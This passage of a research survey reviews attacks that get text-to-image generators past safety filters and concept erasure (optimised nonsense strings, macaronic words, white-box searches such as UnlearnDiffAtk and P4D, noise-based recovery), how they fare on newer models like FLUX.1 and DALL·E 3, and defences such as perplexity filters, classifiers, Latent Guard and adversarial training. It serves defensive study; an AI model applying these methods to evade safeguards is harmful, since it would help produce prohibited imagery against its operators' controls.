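Some doubt remains because random weights are an easy control. An untrained network can't draw natural images of anything. A harder test would use a generator trained on millions of pictures, none of which shows a church. Such a model could draw walls, windows and towers, and the right starting noise might lead it to combine them into a church, even though it had never learned that concept. If TINA+ succeeded there too, its success on erased models would show only that they can still draw in general. The controls also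 leave out nudity, for which TINA+ has its highest average.

*TINA+* offers a second kind of evidence. The starting noises for churches, parachutes, tenches and garbage trucks looked alike, but the activity they caused inside the models fell into four clear groups. Xiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models still contain knowledge of each concept. However, each concept was erased from a separate model, so the groups may partly reflect differences between the four models.

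So the dispute is partly about what counts as erased. Scissorhands resisted most of RECORD's strings for churches, but TINA+ recovered churches from it in 90% of cases. The RECORD result matters more for a service whose users can only type prompts, because TINA+ requires the model's weights, control over the starting noise and a picture of the erased thing. TINA+ therefore mostly gives its users back what they already had. But resistance to prompts is not enough to show that the weights no longer contain an artist's work.

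The newest erasure methods are designed to meet this higher standard. *VisualErase* (October 2026) pairs each picture of a concept with a nearly identical picture that lacks it, and trains the model to move from the first towards the second. It does this with both the original text and an empty prompt, which TINA also uses. A fair test of such a method would combine a text search like RECORD with TINA+, and compare the result with a model that never learned the concept.

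## Do these prompts work on today's image generators?

Most experiments have used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1, which date from 2022 and rely on CLIP-type text encoders. Since then, many developers have added larger language models as text encoders. Some services also use a language model to rewrite each prompt, and they check both the text and the finished picture.

Outsiders can no longer repeat some of the original experiments. OpenAI scheduled DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 for retirement on 12 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. Outsiders therefore can't use DALL·E 2 to find out why "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds.

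### New text encoders

*PROMPTMINER* (2025) lists the text encoders of three generations of Stable Diffusion. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes those of FLUX.1, an open generator from Black Forest Labs.

| Generator | Text encoders |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | OpenAI's CLIP |
| SDXL Turbo | OpenAI's CLIP and a larger open version of CLIP |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Both of these and T5-XXL |
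| FLUX.1 | OpenAI's CLIP and T5-XXL |

T5-XXL comes from a Google language model trained only on text. In FLUX.1, CLIP supplies only a summary of the prompt, while T5 supplies an embedding for each token, which the denoiser processes along with the picture. Jiang and colleagues found that adjusting the CLIP embeddings had a negligible effect on FLUX.1's images. A string that resembles "a bird" only in CLIP's space should therefore have little influence on the picture.

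T5 also has its own tokenizer, so it may split a made-up word in different places, and it was not trained on captioned pictures, so it did not learn to link pieces of words to images. Spingarn and colleagues observed that newer generators often fail on misspellings and rare words, which also suggests that made-up words may work less well on them.

### Old prompts on FLUX.1

*Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) tested older adversarial prompts for nudity on FLUX.1 with no concepts removed. MMA-Diffusion's prompts succeeded 9% of the time. In the original experiments, they had succeeded on the first attempt 68% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 45% on SDXL. The experiments differ, so these percentages are only roughly comparable, but the drop is large.

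Most of the MMA-Diffusion prompts probably lost their meaning when the encoder changed. FLUX.1 may be less able or less likely to draw nudity, but the human-written I2P prompts succeeded in 30% of cases in the same test, even though many of them are not explicit. MMA-Diffusion started from captions that were almost certainly sexual, so its prompts should have done at least as well if they had kept their meaning.

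P4D's prompts did better on FLUX.1, at 47%. Some of them keep the original wording and contain sensitive words, which a new encoder can interpret as well as an old one. The nonsense in P4D's prompts may therefore contribute little to their success.

The evidence on a third method, Ring-A-Bell, is contradictory. Ring-A-Bell compares pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept of interest, such as "a bird on a branch" and "an empty branch". It averages the differences between their embeddings to get a direction for the concept:

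$$\hat c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ E(p_i) - E(p'_i) \right]$$

Here $E$ is the text encoder, $p_i$ is the prompt with the bird and $p'_i$ is the one without it. The method adds a multiple of $\hat c$ to the embedding of another prompt and searches for tokens that match the result. The prompts it finds contain irregular terms and unusual characters.

*Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* reports that three sets of these prompts succeeded on FLUX.1 in 79% to 83% of cases. Jiang and colleagues got only 40%, less than the 44% they got from the original prompts without any attack, though a stronger variant of Ring-A-Bell reached 65%. The gap could be because the two papers probably used different prompts. Jiang and colleagues started from 109 prompts in I2P, while the other paper seems to have used prompts supplied with the attack. Neither result shows conclusively how well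 irregular strings work on FLUX.1.

Jiang and colleagues attribute their low figure to the way T5 represents text. They calculated the direction for nudity from 50 pairs of prompts and looked up the five nearest words in each encoder's vocabulary. All five were closely related to nudity in CLIP, but in T5 they were "matter", "taking", "according", "leader" and "discipline". They conclude that T5 represents the meaning of whole sentences, which makes methods that depend on single words less effective.

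Another of their experiments fits this conclusion less well. They shuffled a prompt about a red car on a mountain highway into "driving highway A car red mountain on a beautiful", and FLUX.1 still drew a red car, mountains and a highway. They take this as more evidence that T5 captures the overall meaning. But we would expect the same result if each word contributed to the picture mostly on its own, as Spingarn and colleagues found for newer generators. The concept direction may be useless in T5 even if single tokens have definite effects on the picture.

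The age of a prompt set also matters for newer safety research. *FlowErase-RL* and *FlowErase-OPD*, both from 2026, use 1,000 published MMA-Diffusion prompts to test concept removal in flow-matching generators. If an unmodified generator draws nothing prohibited for nine out of ten of these prompts, a low success rate after concept removal is weak evidence that the removal worked. Judging the removal therefore requires the same generator's success rate beforehand.

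### New searches on FLUX.1

A search that uses FLUX.1 itself gives a very different result. Jiang and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk on the unmodified generator and on seven versions from which they had erased nudity. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Version of FLUX.1 | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 44% | 100% |
| ESD, weaker setting | 21% | 76% |
| ESD, stronger setting | 15% | 71% |
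| EraseAnything, designed for FLUX.1 | 29% | 83% |
| ConceptPrune, which removes selected parts of the network | 10% | 64% |

The result for the weaker ESD setting is almost the same as on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where Zhang and colleagues measured 20% without an attack and 76% with UnlearnDiffAtk. The close match is partly luck, since the prompts were different. Even so, the new encoder and the new type of denoiser gave no visible protection against a white-box search.

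Jiang and colleagues write that earlier attacks "perform poorly on Flux", which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They also complain about speed, because T5's embeddings for a prompt contain up to $256 \times 4{,}096$ numbers, nearly 18 times as many as CLIP's $77 \times 768$, and a search took more than 20 minutes per prompt. That complaint is less convincing than it seems, since UnlearnDiffAtk had needed about 26 minutes on Stable Diffusion 1.4, though on a different graphics card.

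Two other weaknesses in the evidence matter more. UnlearnDiffAtk often produced collapsed or corrupted pictures on FLUX.1, so a successful attack may be less significant than one on the older model. The comparison also lacks a random-token baseline. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, random tokens alone accounted for about two thirds of the extra failures for nudity under ESD, and the same could be true here.

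The attack also worked on harmless things. After EraseAnything removed objects such as cars, a CLIP classifier detected them in 25% of cases without an attack and in 93% with UnlearnDiffAtk. Van Gogh's style was much harder to bring back. After ESD was applied to FLUX.1, the attack succeeded for 2% of prompts by the strict "top 1" measure and 24% by "top 3", compared with 32% and 76% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. FLUX.1 may never have been good at the style, since *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* notes that the unmodified generator seems to lack many art styles.

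Jiang and colleagues also studied how concept removal works in FLUX.1. The methods they examined reduced the model's attention to the tokens that name the concept, so other tokens might still produce the same picture. Their attack, ReFlux, raises this attention again by retraining a small part of the model. It succeeded in 72% to 99% of cases for nudity, but it changes the model's weights, so it doesn't show what a prompt alone can do.

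Concept removal may even be weaker on the newer design. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025), a different paper with almost the same title, used an automatic detector to count exposed body parts in pictures from 931 I2P prompts. After ESD, the detector found 275 in FLUX.1's pictures and 197 in Stable Diffusion 1.4's. After UCE, it found 245 and 83, respectively. Part of the difference could come from how much nudity each model generated before the removal.

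For Qwen-Image, another recent open generator, no published test of MMA-Diffusion, SneakyPrompt, P4D or UnlearnDiffAtk has come to light.

### When a language model rewrites the prompt

A commercial service may change a prompt before it reaches any text encoder. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) studied how OpenAI had arranged the safeguards of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. OpenAI had not published the details, so the researchers inferred them from response times, refusals and other behaviour that ordinary users can observe.

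DALL·E 2 appears to have used a word list followed by a slower second filter. Villa and colleagues tried 25 forbidden words and names and misspelled versions of each. DALL·E 2 refused all of them, but the misspelled versions seem to have passed the word list and been blocked by the second filter. Villa and colleagues suggest that this filter compared embeddings, though they could not confirm it.

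In DALL·E 3, a language model first expanded the user's prompt into a more detailed description. It could also refuse the request or leave out details such as the names of public figures. A text filter then apparently checked the new description, and an image checker examined the finished picture.

DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 did not use the same filters. Of 84 adversarial prompts, both services accepted 47 and both refused 18. DALL·E 2 alone refused 8, and DALL·E 3 alone refused 11.

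Villa and colleagues also measured how rewriting changed the harmfulness of a prompt. OpenAI's public moderation tool gives a text 11 scores, one for each kind of harm. Villa and colleagues treated the scores as a list of numbers, $m$, and compared its length before and after rewriting:

$$\text{change} = \frac{\lVert m_{\text{new}} \rVert - \lVert m_{\text{old}} \rVert}{\lVert m_{\text{old}} \rVert} \times 100\%$$

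For the 33 English prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted, the median change in length was about −84%, which would be a fall from 0.80 to 0.13, for example. The mean was −64%, so the rewriting must have softened some prompts much less than others. The measure applies only to the text, so it doesn't show that the pictures became less harmful by the same amount.

If a service prohibits birds, rewriting could stop a macaronic word such as "uccoisegeljaros" from working in two ways. The language model might treat the word as the name of an imaginary place and describe a landscape without a bird. Or it might translate the pieces and write "a flock of colourful birds", which the generator could draw easily but a filter that checks the rewritten text could also catch easily. The word would work as it did on DALL·E 2 only if the language model copied it into the new description, or described a bird in words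 that the filter did not detect.

The long strings from MMA-Diffusion would probably lose more of their effect, because a model that writes fluent descriptions is unlikely to keep their brackets and fragments.

Rewriting also makes prompts less reusable. Villa and colleagues noticed that DALL·E 3 sometimes accepted a prompt it had refused before, or refused one it had accepted, probably because the language model wrote a different description each time. On DALL·E 2, every SneakyPrompt prompt that had passed once passed again. Inconsistent results also give a search like SneakyPrompt's less reliable feedback, so it probably needs more queries.

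Published results for DALL·E 3 do not show which of these outcomes was common. P4D's prompts succeeded in about 9% of cases in early 2024, while Ye and colleagues reported 65% for MacPrompt's macaronic words without giving the number of attempts. A language model can probably decode a macaronic word more easily than an optimised string, which could explain the difference, but the experiments are too dissimilar to compare. DALL·E 3 returned the rewritten prompt with each picture, so researchers could have counted how often a nonsense string was dropped, translated or copied, but no such count seems to have been published.

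### OpenAI's tests of its current safeguards

OpenAI released its newest image model, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026. People create 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's services, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). OpenAI's system cards for the two previous versions describe its safety tests and give detailed figures.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes several checks in sequence. Classifiers first decide whether to refuse the request. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's rules, then checks the text and any pictures the user supplied, and later the finished picture. In "thinking" mode, a language model also plans the picture and tries to turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

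OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures. It let the generator make them, graded the results automatically, and recorded which pictures each layer of checks would have stopped.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Prohibited pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt checks | 77.2% | 47.8% |
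| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Prohibited pictures missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Thinking mode produced far fewer prohibited pictures, but the checks missed a larger share of them. Requests that keep their harmful meaning through the planning stage may be the hardest to recognise.

The layers are useful together because they mostly fail on different pictures. If their errors in instant mode were completely independent, both would miss

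$$(1 - 0.772) \times (1 - 0.873) \approx 2.9\%$$

of the prohibited pictures. The measured figure was 3.9%. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 12.1%, and the measured figure was 12.5%.

An image check doesn't depend on how the user worded the prompt, so it can also catch pictures made from nonsense strings. If these strings always got past the prompt checks but otherwise behaved like OpenAI's test prompts in instant mode, the image check alone would have missed 87 of the 3,112 pictures, or 2.8%, compared with 0.9% for both layers together. The real figure could be lower if the prompt checks catch some of the strings or the generator can't interpret them.

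Images 2.5 followed in September 2026 in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model now makes the first decision about whether a request breaks the rules. In a new test, users would have seen a prohibited picture for 1.09% of the adversarial prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0. Neither new version's rate was statistically significantly different from that of Images 2.0.

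The figure for Images 2.0 had been 0.9% in the April test, so the result evidently depends on how OpenAI runs the test. OpenAI also used a fixed set of prompts, but an attacker can keep changing a prompt until it works.

Neither card has a separate result for nonsense strings or mixed languages. The card for Images 2.5 includes "jailbreak attempts", prompts meant to get around the safeguards, but combines them with religious figures, compromising pictures of real people and other topics. Outsiders can't run P4D or UnlearnDiffAtk on these models without the weights. OpenAI has not disclosed whether Images 2.0 is a diffusion model, according to The Next Web.

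### A problem with CLIP, or with separate models?

This evidence may mean that nonsense strings were a weakness of a particular generation of text encoders. MMA-Diffusion's prompts performed poorly on FLUX.1, and CLIP's embeddings have little influence on that generator, both of which support this reading. It is well supported for strings that researchers found with CLIP and then tried elsewhere.

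Methods that search for these prompts can still work on at least one newer model. With access to FLUX.1's gradients, UnlearnDiffAtk brought erased content back about as often as it did on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Changing the text encoder may make a published list of strings obsolete, but anyone with the new model's weights can search for more. Attackers don't have this access to closed services, and there is too little public evidence to tell whether newly found strings would work on them.

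On the other reading, the underlying problem is that the filter and the generator interpret prompts differently, which can happen without nonsense words or CLIP. Villa and colleagues found that DALL·E 3's language model and its image generator sometimes understood the same ordinary sentence differently. Using one language model for several of these tasks might reduce the mismatch.

*Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) and *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) report that prompts in ordinary language can also evade the safeguards of newer generators. Mustafa and colleagues tested Gemini, Qwen, Sora and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and reported success rates of up to 74%.

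The comparison between ordinary language and optimised prompts covered only Stable Diffusion 1.4. Within four attempts, the best optimisation method succeeded for 87% of prompts and the best ordinary-language approach for 72%. Optimisation still had an advantage on this 2022 model, where a search can use the CLIP encoder directly. On a service that rewrites prompts, the advantage could easily reverse, because a language model is more likely to preserve the meaning of a normal sentence than of a nonsense string.

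## Which defences stop these prompts, and at what cost?

Every filter misses some prompts that it should block and raises false alarms by blocking some that it should allow. Almost all prompts on a large service are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate affects many people.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a service receives 10 million prompts, of which 1,000 are adversarial. Its filter catches 95% of the adversarial prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

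$$0.95 \times 1{,}000 = 950 \qquad\qquad 0.01 \times 9{,}999{,}000 \approx 100{,}000$$

The filter blocks 950 adversarial prompts and about 100,000 legitimate ones, so more than 99% of its refusals are mistakes. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for mistakes to make up only half of the refusals.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a measure that accounts for both missed malicious prompts and false alarms. The tester sets the threshold so that the filter catches 95% of malicious prompts, then measures the share of harmless prompts it flags. According to the survey, frequent false alarms are unacceptable in commercial use.

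### Refusing unknown words

Millière proposed refusing every prompt that contains a word missing from a comprehensive multilingual vocabulary. This would stop "uccoisegeljaros" and any other nonsense string, whatever image it would produce. As Millière acknowledged, it would also block many prompts that contain proper names or spelling mistakes. For example, a user couldn't include an invented name for a dragon.

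Nor would a vocabulary list stop a search that uses the dictionary. SneakyPrompt succeeded almost as often when a filter refused all non-English words.

### Flagging improbable text

A less drastic check measures how predictable the text is. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity summarises these probabilities:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

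Here $w_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. The filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

Optimised gibberish has very high perplexity because the search selects tokens for their effect on the generator, whether or not they form a sentence. *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) reports a mean perplexity of 4,736 for Ring-A-Bell prompts, compared with 505 for the original I2P prompts. A simple perplexity threshold should catch most of this gibberish.

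Fluent adversarial prompts don't stand out in this way. BEAP, the attack that *Erased but Exploitable* introduces, writes readable prompts with a mean perplexity between 569 and 653. A separate gibberish detector flagged 26% of the prompts from BEAP's main version, compared with 51% of the original I2P prompts. One likely reason for the higher rate among the originals is that people often write image prompts as lists of keywords, artists' names and camera settings.

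*When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) tested a perplexity filter at two thresholds on prompts from Inception, an attack that spreads a request over several turns of a conversation. At a threshold of 400, the filter flagged harmless prompts about as often as unsafe ones, or more often. At 1,000, it missed more than 80% of the unsafe prompts. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found a similar result for language models. A perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 test records with fluent prompts at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the attacks succeeded.

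A macaronic word in an English sentence falls between these cases. Suppose a prompt has 12 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 50, and an invented word of four tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is then about 281, below both thresholds.

A filter could instead average over short stretches of text, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes. In the example, the four tokens of the invented word would have a perplexity of 50,000. But a rare surname or a typing error could stand out just as clearly. Code, web addresses and mathematics could also cause many false alarms, according to the Gemini paper, which is about malicious instructions hidden in material such as e-mails.

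### Cleaning or translating the prompt

A service can remove the strange parts of a prompt instead of refusing it. Yang, Gao and colleagues tried this on 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts by having GPT-3.5 delete special characters and words that were not in the dictionary. After this cleaning, 870 of the prompts still made Stable Diffusion produce prohibited pictures. An attacker could also search only for prompts made of dictionary words.

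Cleaning should work better against macaronic words. Deleting the two invented words from "An eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling" leaves nothing to suggest a lizard or a butterfly. Cleaning would also remove a name invented by an honest user, but that user would still get a picture. When a language model rewrites the whole prompt, as in DALL-E 3, the result depends on whether the model drops, translates or copies an invented word.

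In *GuardT2I*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) use a language model to translate the prompt's embedding, instead of its words, into readable text, which the service then checks. If a nonsense string has nearly the same embedding as "a bird", the translation should mention a bird, and a service that prohibits birds can refuse the prompt. This addresses the main weakness of ordinary prompt filters, which is that they may interpret a string differently from the generator. In the paper's tests, the defence performed much better on adversarial prompts than commercial moderation tools from OpenAI and Microsoft.

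### Classifiers and embedding filters

A classifier learns from examples instead of relying on a list. In *DiffGuard*, El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three small language models on about 250,000 texts, 60% of them safe. The largest model has 125 million parameters.

Nearly all versions of DiffGuard missed less than 3% of MMA-Diffusion prompts. This fits earlier evidence that these prompts keep a meaning text classifiers can recognise. The training data may also have helped, because DiffGuard was trained partly on explicit LAION captions, and MMA-Diffusion's target prompts also came from a LAION collection.

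The false-alarm rate depended heavily on how the text was prepared. The smallest model El Khader and colleagues used flagged 45% of the harmless prompts on raw text, but only 2% after they removed punctuation, numbers and similar clutter from the test prompts. These harmless prompts were tidy sentences written by another language model, Llama 3. The same version flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in a more varied collection.

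In DiffGuard's second test, on SneakyPrompt, the best version missed 3.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged 3.9% of the harmless ones. These results are less informative than they seem, because the test probably measured how well DiffGuard recognises the original requests, before SneakyPrompt disguised them. The set contained 200 harmful prompts, the same number as SneakyPrompt's original targets, and the published example is a plain English sentence.

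*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024), one of the filters in the MacPrompt experiments, works on embeddings. It adds a small trainable layer to CLIP's text encoder. If the prohibited concept were "bird", the training data would include "a bird on a branch" and a similar but safe sentence, such as "a leaf on a branch". Training moves the first sentence's embedding closer to that of "bird" and the second's further away. The layer uses cross-attention to give more weight to the tokens that matter for the concept, so "on a branch" has less influence.

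The program compares each user's prompt with every concept on a list and blocks the prompt if any concept is close enough. A developer can add concepts without retraining the program. Liu and colleagues tested this with 145 concepts that were not in the training data. Half of the prompts were safe, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Filter | Prompt names the concept | Prompt uses a synonym | Prompt uses an optimised string |
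|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Plain CLIP similarity | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| Language model with 7 billion parameters | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

Against optimised strings, the word list did no better than guessing, and plain CLIP similarity did only slightly better. The language model did best but took 0.38 seconds per prompt. Latent Guard took about a millisecond with a list of 578 concepts.

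Latent Guard works from CLIP embeddings, and the search that produced the optimised strings gave them nearly the same embeddings as the original prompts. Latent Guard should therefore do well on these strings. But it missed most macaronic words, which MacPrompt's search chooses by their effect on the picture.

Latent Guard was also less accurate on prompt collections that its developers had not written for it, scoring 79% on one and 70% on another. In a further test on the first collection, Liu and colleagues replaced every blocked picture with a blank image and ran automatic detectors on the whole set. The detectors found prohibited content in 2.9% of images with Latent Guard, compared with 31.5% with the word list. So few bad pictures remained that many of Latent Guard's errors must have been false alarms or missed prompts that sounded harmful but produced harmless pictures.

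### Filters for many languages

A filter trained only on English may not recognise a harmful request in another language. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's guard model, which is a language model trained to judge whether content is safe. It has 4 billion parameters, covers 12 languages and accepts a picture along with the text.

Singh and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 at best. On one multilingual test, the scores ranged from 0.78 for Thai to 0.85 for English. On another, the model did about as well in Vietnamese and Russian, which were not among its 12 training languages, as in English. Performance varied more between tests than between languages. The model caught 94% of the harmful prompts in one collection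 and 56% in another.

The model takes about 33 milliseconds to check a text on a data-centre graphics card, which is fast enough to check every prompt. It should help with whole foreign words and mixed-language sentences. None of the reported tests used macaronic words or optimised strings for image generators, so it is unclear whether the model can decode "uccoisegeljaros". Singh and colleagues warn that it may block too much from some communities and miss harm expressed in less common dialects and languages.

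### Who gets refused by mistake?

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, August 2026) audits how image-safety systems handle English dialects. The researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from standard American English into five dialects, producing 23,080 new prompts. To check that the meaning had survived, they had a different model translate each one back into standard English.

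They then ran three text filters: NSFW-T, an open classifier; Latent Guard; and OpenAI's moderation tool. These are the results for the original prompts and each dialect:

| Filter and measure | Standard American | African American | Chicano | Singaporean | Indian | Jamaican |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T: harmless prompts flagged | 15.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% | 21.3% | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| Latent Guard: harmless prompts flagged | 3.8% | 8.1% | 2.8% | 8.6% | 1.3% | 6.5% |
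| NSFW-T: harmful prompts caught | 71.6% | 88.1% | 76.1% | 74.1% | 69.4% | 73.2% |
| Latent Guard: harmful prompts caught | 37.3% | 52.4% | 45.2% | 41.9% | 34.6% | 41.7% |
| OpenAI: harmful prompts caught | 30.0% | 26.9% | 28.2% | 28.5% | 29.8% | 25.4% |

Dialect affects each filter's errors differently. NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts almost three times as often in Chicano English as in standard English, but only half as often in Jamaican English. OpenAI's tool flagged at most 0.25% of harmless prompts in any dialect, but it caught somewhat fewer harmful prompts in dialect. Latent Guard's false alarms more than doubled for African American and Singaporean English. It also flagged more harmful prompts in dialect, which Kim and colleagues describe as flagging too many, although catching more harmful prompts is not a mistake in itself.

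The filters in the table also differ in how they balance false alarms against missed harmful prompts. In the example with 10 million prompts, NSFW-T would wrongly refuse about 1.6 million at its false-alarm rate for standard English. OpenAI's tool, with a false-alarm rate of 0.21%, would wrongly refuse about 21,000, but it missed 70% of the harmful prompts in this test.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the filters were reacting to dialect or to any unusual text. They added random typing errors to the standard prompts until CLIP's embedding had shifted as far as it did for the dialect version. The errors changed NSFW-T's false-alarm rate by less than half a percentage point, so this classifier was reacting to something specific to the dialects. They raised Latent Guard's false-alarm rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, so it also wrongly blocks more harmless prompts from people who misspell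 words. For three of the five dialects, the typing errors raised Latent Guard's rate more than the dialect did.

Safeguards inside the generator also differed. With PromptGuard, which adds trained "pseudowords" to the prompt, pictures matched harmless requests markedly less well in 20% of cases for standard English and 50% for Chicano English. With SLD, which changes the guidance during generation, this happened in less than 1% of cases in every dialect. The measure is rough, because a change in style or layout can also lower the match. Without safeguards, the dialects had little effect on how harmful Stable Diffusion's pictures were.

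To look for the cause, Kim and colleagues trained a classifier like NSFW-T on standard English alone. Its false-alarm rate differed between standard English and the dialects by 11.5 percentage points on average. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data, the gap almost disappeared. Adding a small amount of dialect data may therefore be enough, but the same language model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing. Real speakers write less uniformly, and Kim and colleagues had no native speakers check the prompts.

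The audit doesn't cover people who mix languages or invent names, but they probably face similar problems. Many prompts in *Going PLACES* combine English with a local language. A filter that treats unfamiliar words as suspicious would refuse some harmless prompts of this kind.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests used prompts that researchers had written or optimised before the defence existed. A real attacker can test new prompts against the defence and keep those that work. If a filter catches 99% of an attacker's prompts, about ten out of 1,000 different prompts will get through. If the filter is public, the attacker can run these trials on their own computer, where the service won't detect them.

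Tests therefore need an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. *AEIOU* (2024) tests its filter of the same name against modified versions of SneakyPrompt (black-box) and MMA-Diffusion (white-box). It measures both the success rate and how much of the target's meaning the adversarial prompt keeps, since an attacker gains little from a prompt that loses that meaning.

Many evaluations still omit attacks adapted to the defence being tested. *FADE* (2026) presents a concept-removal method for video generators that had the lowest attack success rates in a comparison on four sets of attacks, including P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and MMA-Diffusion. The paper states that its evaluation did not include adaptive attacks on the method's own components.

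Old attacks can change which defence looks best. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) compares concept-removal methods on SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. UCE was relatively weak on ordinary prompts but among the best against UnlearnDiffAtk, while SAEUron showed the opposite pattern. The paper attributes this to the attacks' limited transfer between models and recommends developing adversarial tests specifically for SDXL-Turbo.

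A defence can also seem strong because it hinders the search for prompts that bypass it. Chin and colleagues found this effect, called information obfuscation, in SLD. An adaptive test should therefore include a search with the defence switched off.

### Concept removal trained against adversarial prompts

Adversarial training makes an attacker part of the defence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, applied it to ESD and called the result AdvUnlearn. Their program repeats two steps:

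1. It searches for an addition to the prompt that makes the current model draw the erased concept again. The search uses the same kind of loss as P4D.
2. It changes the model's weights so that the new prompt no longer works.

To erase the concept "bird", for example, ordinary ESD would train only on that word. AdvUnlearn would also train on whatever currently substitutes for it, and that substitute changes as the model does.

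The first version damaged harmless pictures, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

$$L = L_{ESD}(\theta, c_a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t \mid \tilde c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t \mid \tilde c) \rVert_2^2 \,\right]$$

Here $c_a$ is the adversarial prompt from the first step, $\tilde c$ is a harmless text such as "a photo of" followed by an object, and $\theta^*$ is the original model's weights. The new term penalises changes in the model's predictions on harmless texts, and $\gamma$ scales the penalty. The harmless texts came from a set of 243, from which a language model had removed anything related to the erased concept.

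The table shows the results for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk. The FID score compares pictures from harmless prompts with real photographs, and lower is better.

| Model | Part that training changes | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training only | Denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
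| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Using the penalty in the denoiser restored most of the picture quality but undid much of the protection. Changing the text encoder instead gave a much better balance between the two. The low attack success rate for ESD in the text encoder has little value, because an FID of 59 means the model has become much worse at drawing ordinary things.

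AdvUnlearn's best version degrades harmless pictures more than its FID score indicates. The score for how well these pictures match their prompts fell from 0.311 to 0.290. ESD scored 0.302, and only one of the five other methods in the comparison did worse than AdvUnlearn. Training also takes nearly 22 hours on one graphics card, for 1,000 rounds of about 79 seconds each. A quicker version takes about three and a half hours, but attacks on it succeed 29% of the time.

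AdvUnlearn removed narrower concepts more easily. The attack succeeded for 2% of prompts about Van Gogh's style and 6% of those about churches, and picture quality suffered less. Another method, Scissorhands, also held the attack to 6% for churches, but its pictures were worse, with an FID of 68 compared with AdvUnlearn's 18.

AdvUnlearn protects mainly against text that a user can type. CCE, an attack that feeds a learned embedding directly into the model, still succeeded in 39% of cases for nudity and in 24% to 48% for styles and objects. TINA+ also brings back the removed content by finding a starting noise that produces it.

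A developer can move the changed text encoder to another generator that uses the same kind of encoder. This worked well in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where 16% of attacks succeeded, but less well in DreamShaper, a customised model, where the attack success rate fell only from 90% to 61%. It would probably do little for FLUX.1, whose pictures hardly depend on CLIP's token embeddings.

Several later methods, including AEGIS by Li and colleagues, try to improve the balance. AEGIS trains the model to move away from an optimised embedding near the centre of a group of related words, instead of from a single word. It also removes the part of each quality-preserving update that would work against the erasure, so it needs no set of harmless texts. In the first experiment, adding the new target cut the attack success rate for nudity from 76% to 26% for ESD and from 65% to 6% for AdvUnlearn. The 65% matches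 the rate for AdvUnlearn's weaker denoiser version, and the improvement is much smaller when compared with the text-encoder version's 21%.

*UnHype* (2026) reports that UnlearnDiffAtk attacks succeeded 0% of the time against its own method and 3.4% of the time against AdvUnlearn. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had measured a 21% success rate against AdvUnlearn, but the two papers used different sets of prompts, so a rate from one can't serve as a baseline for the other.

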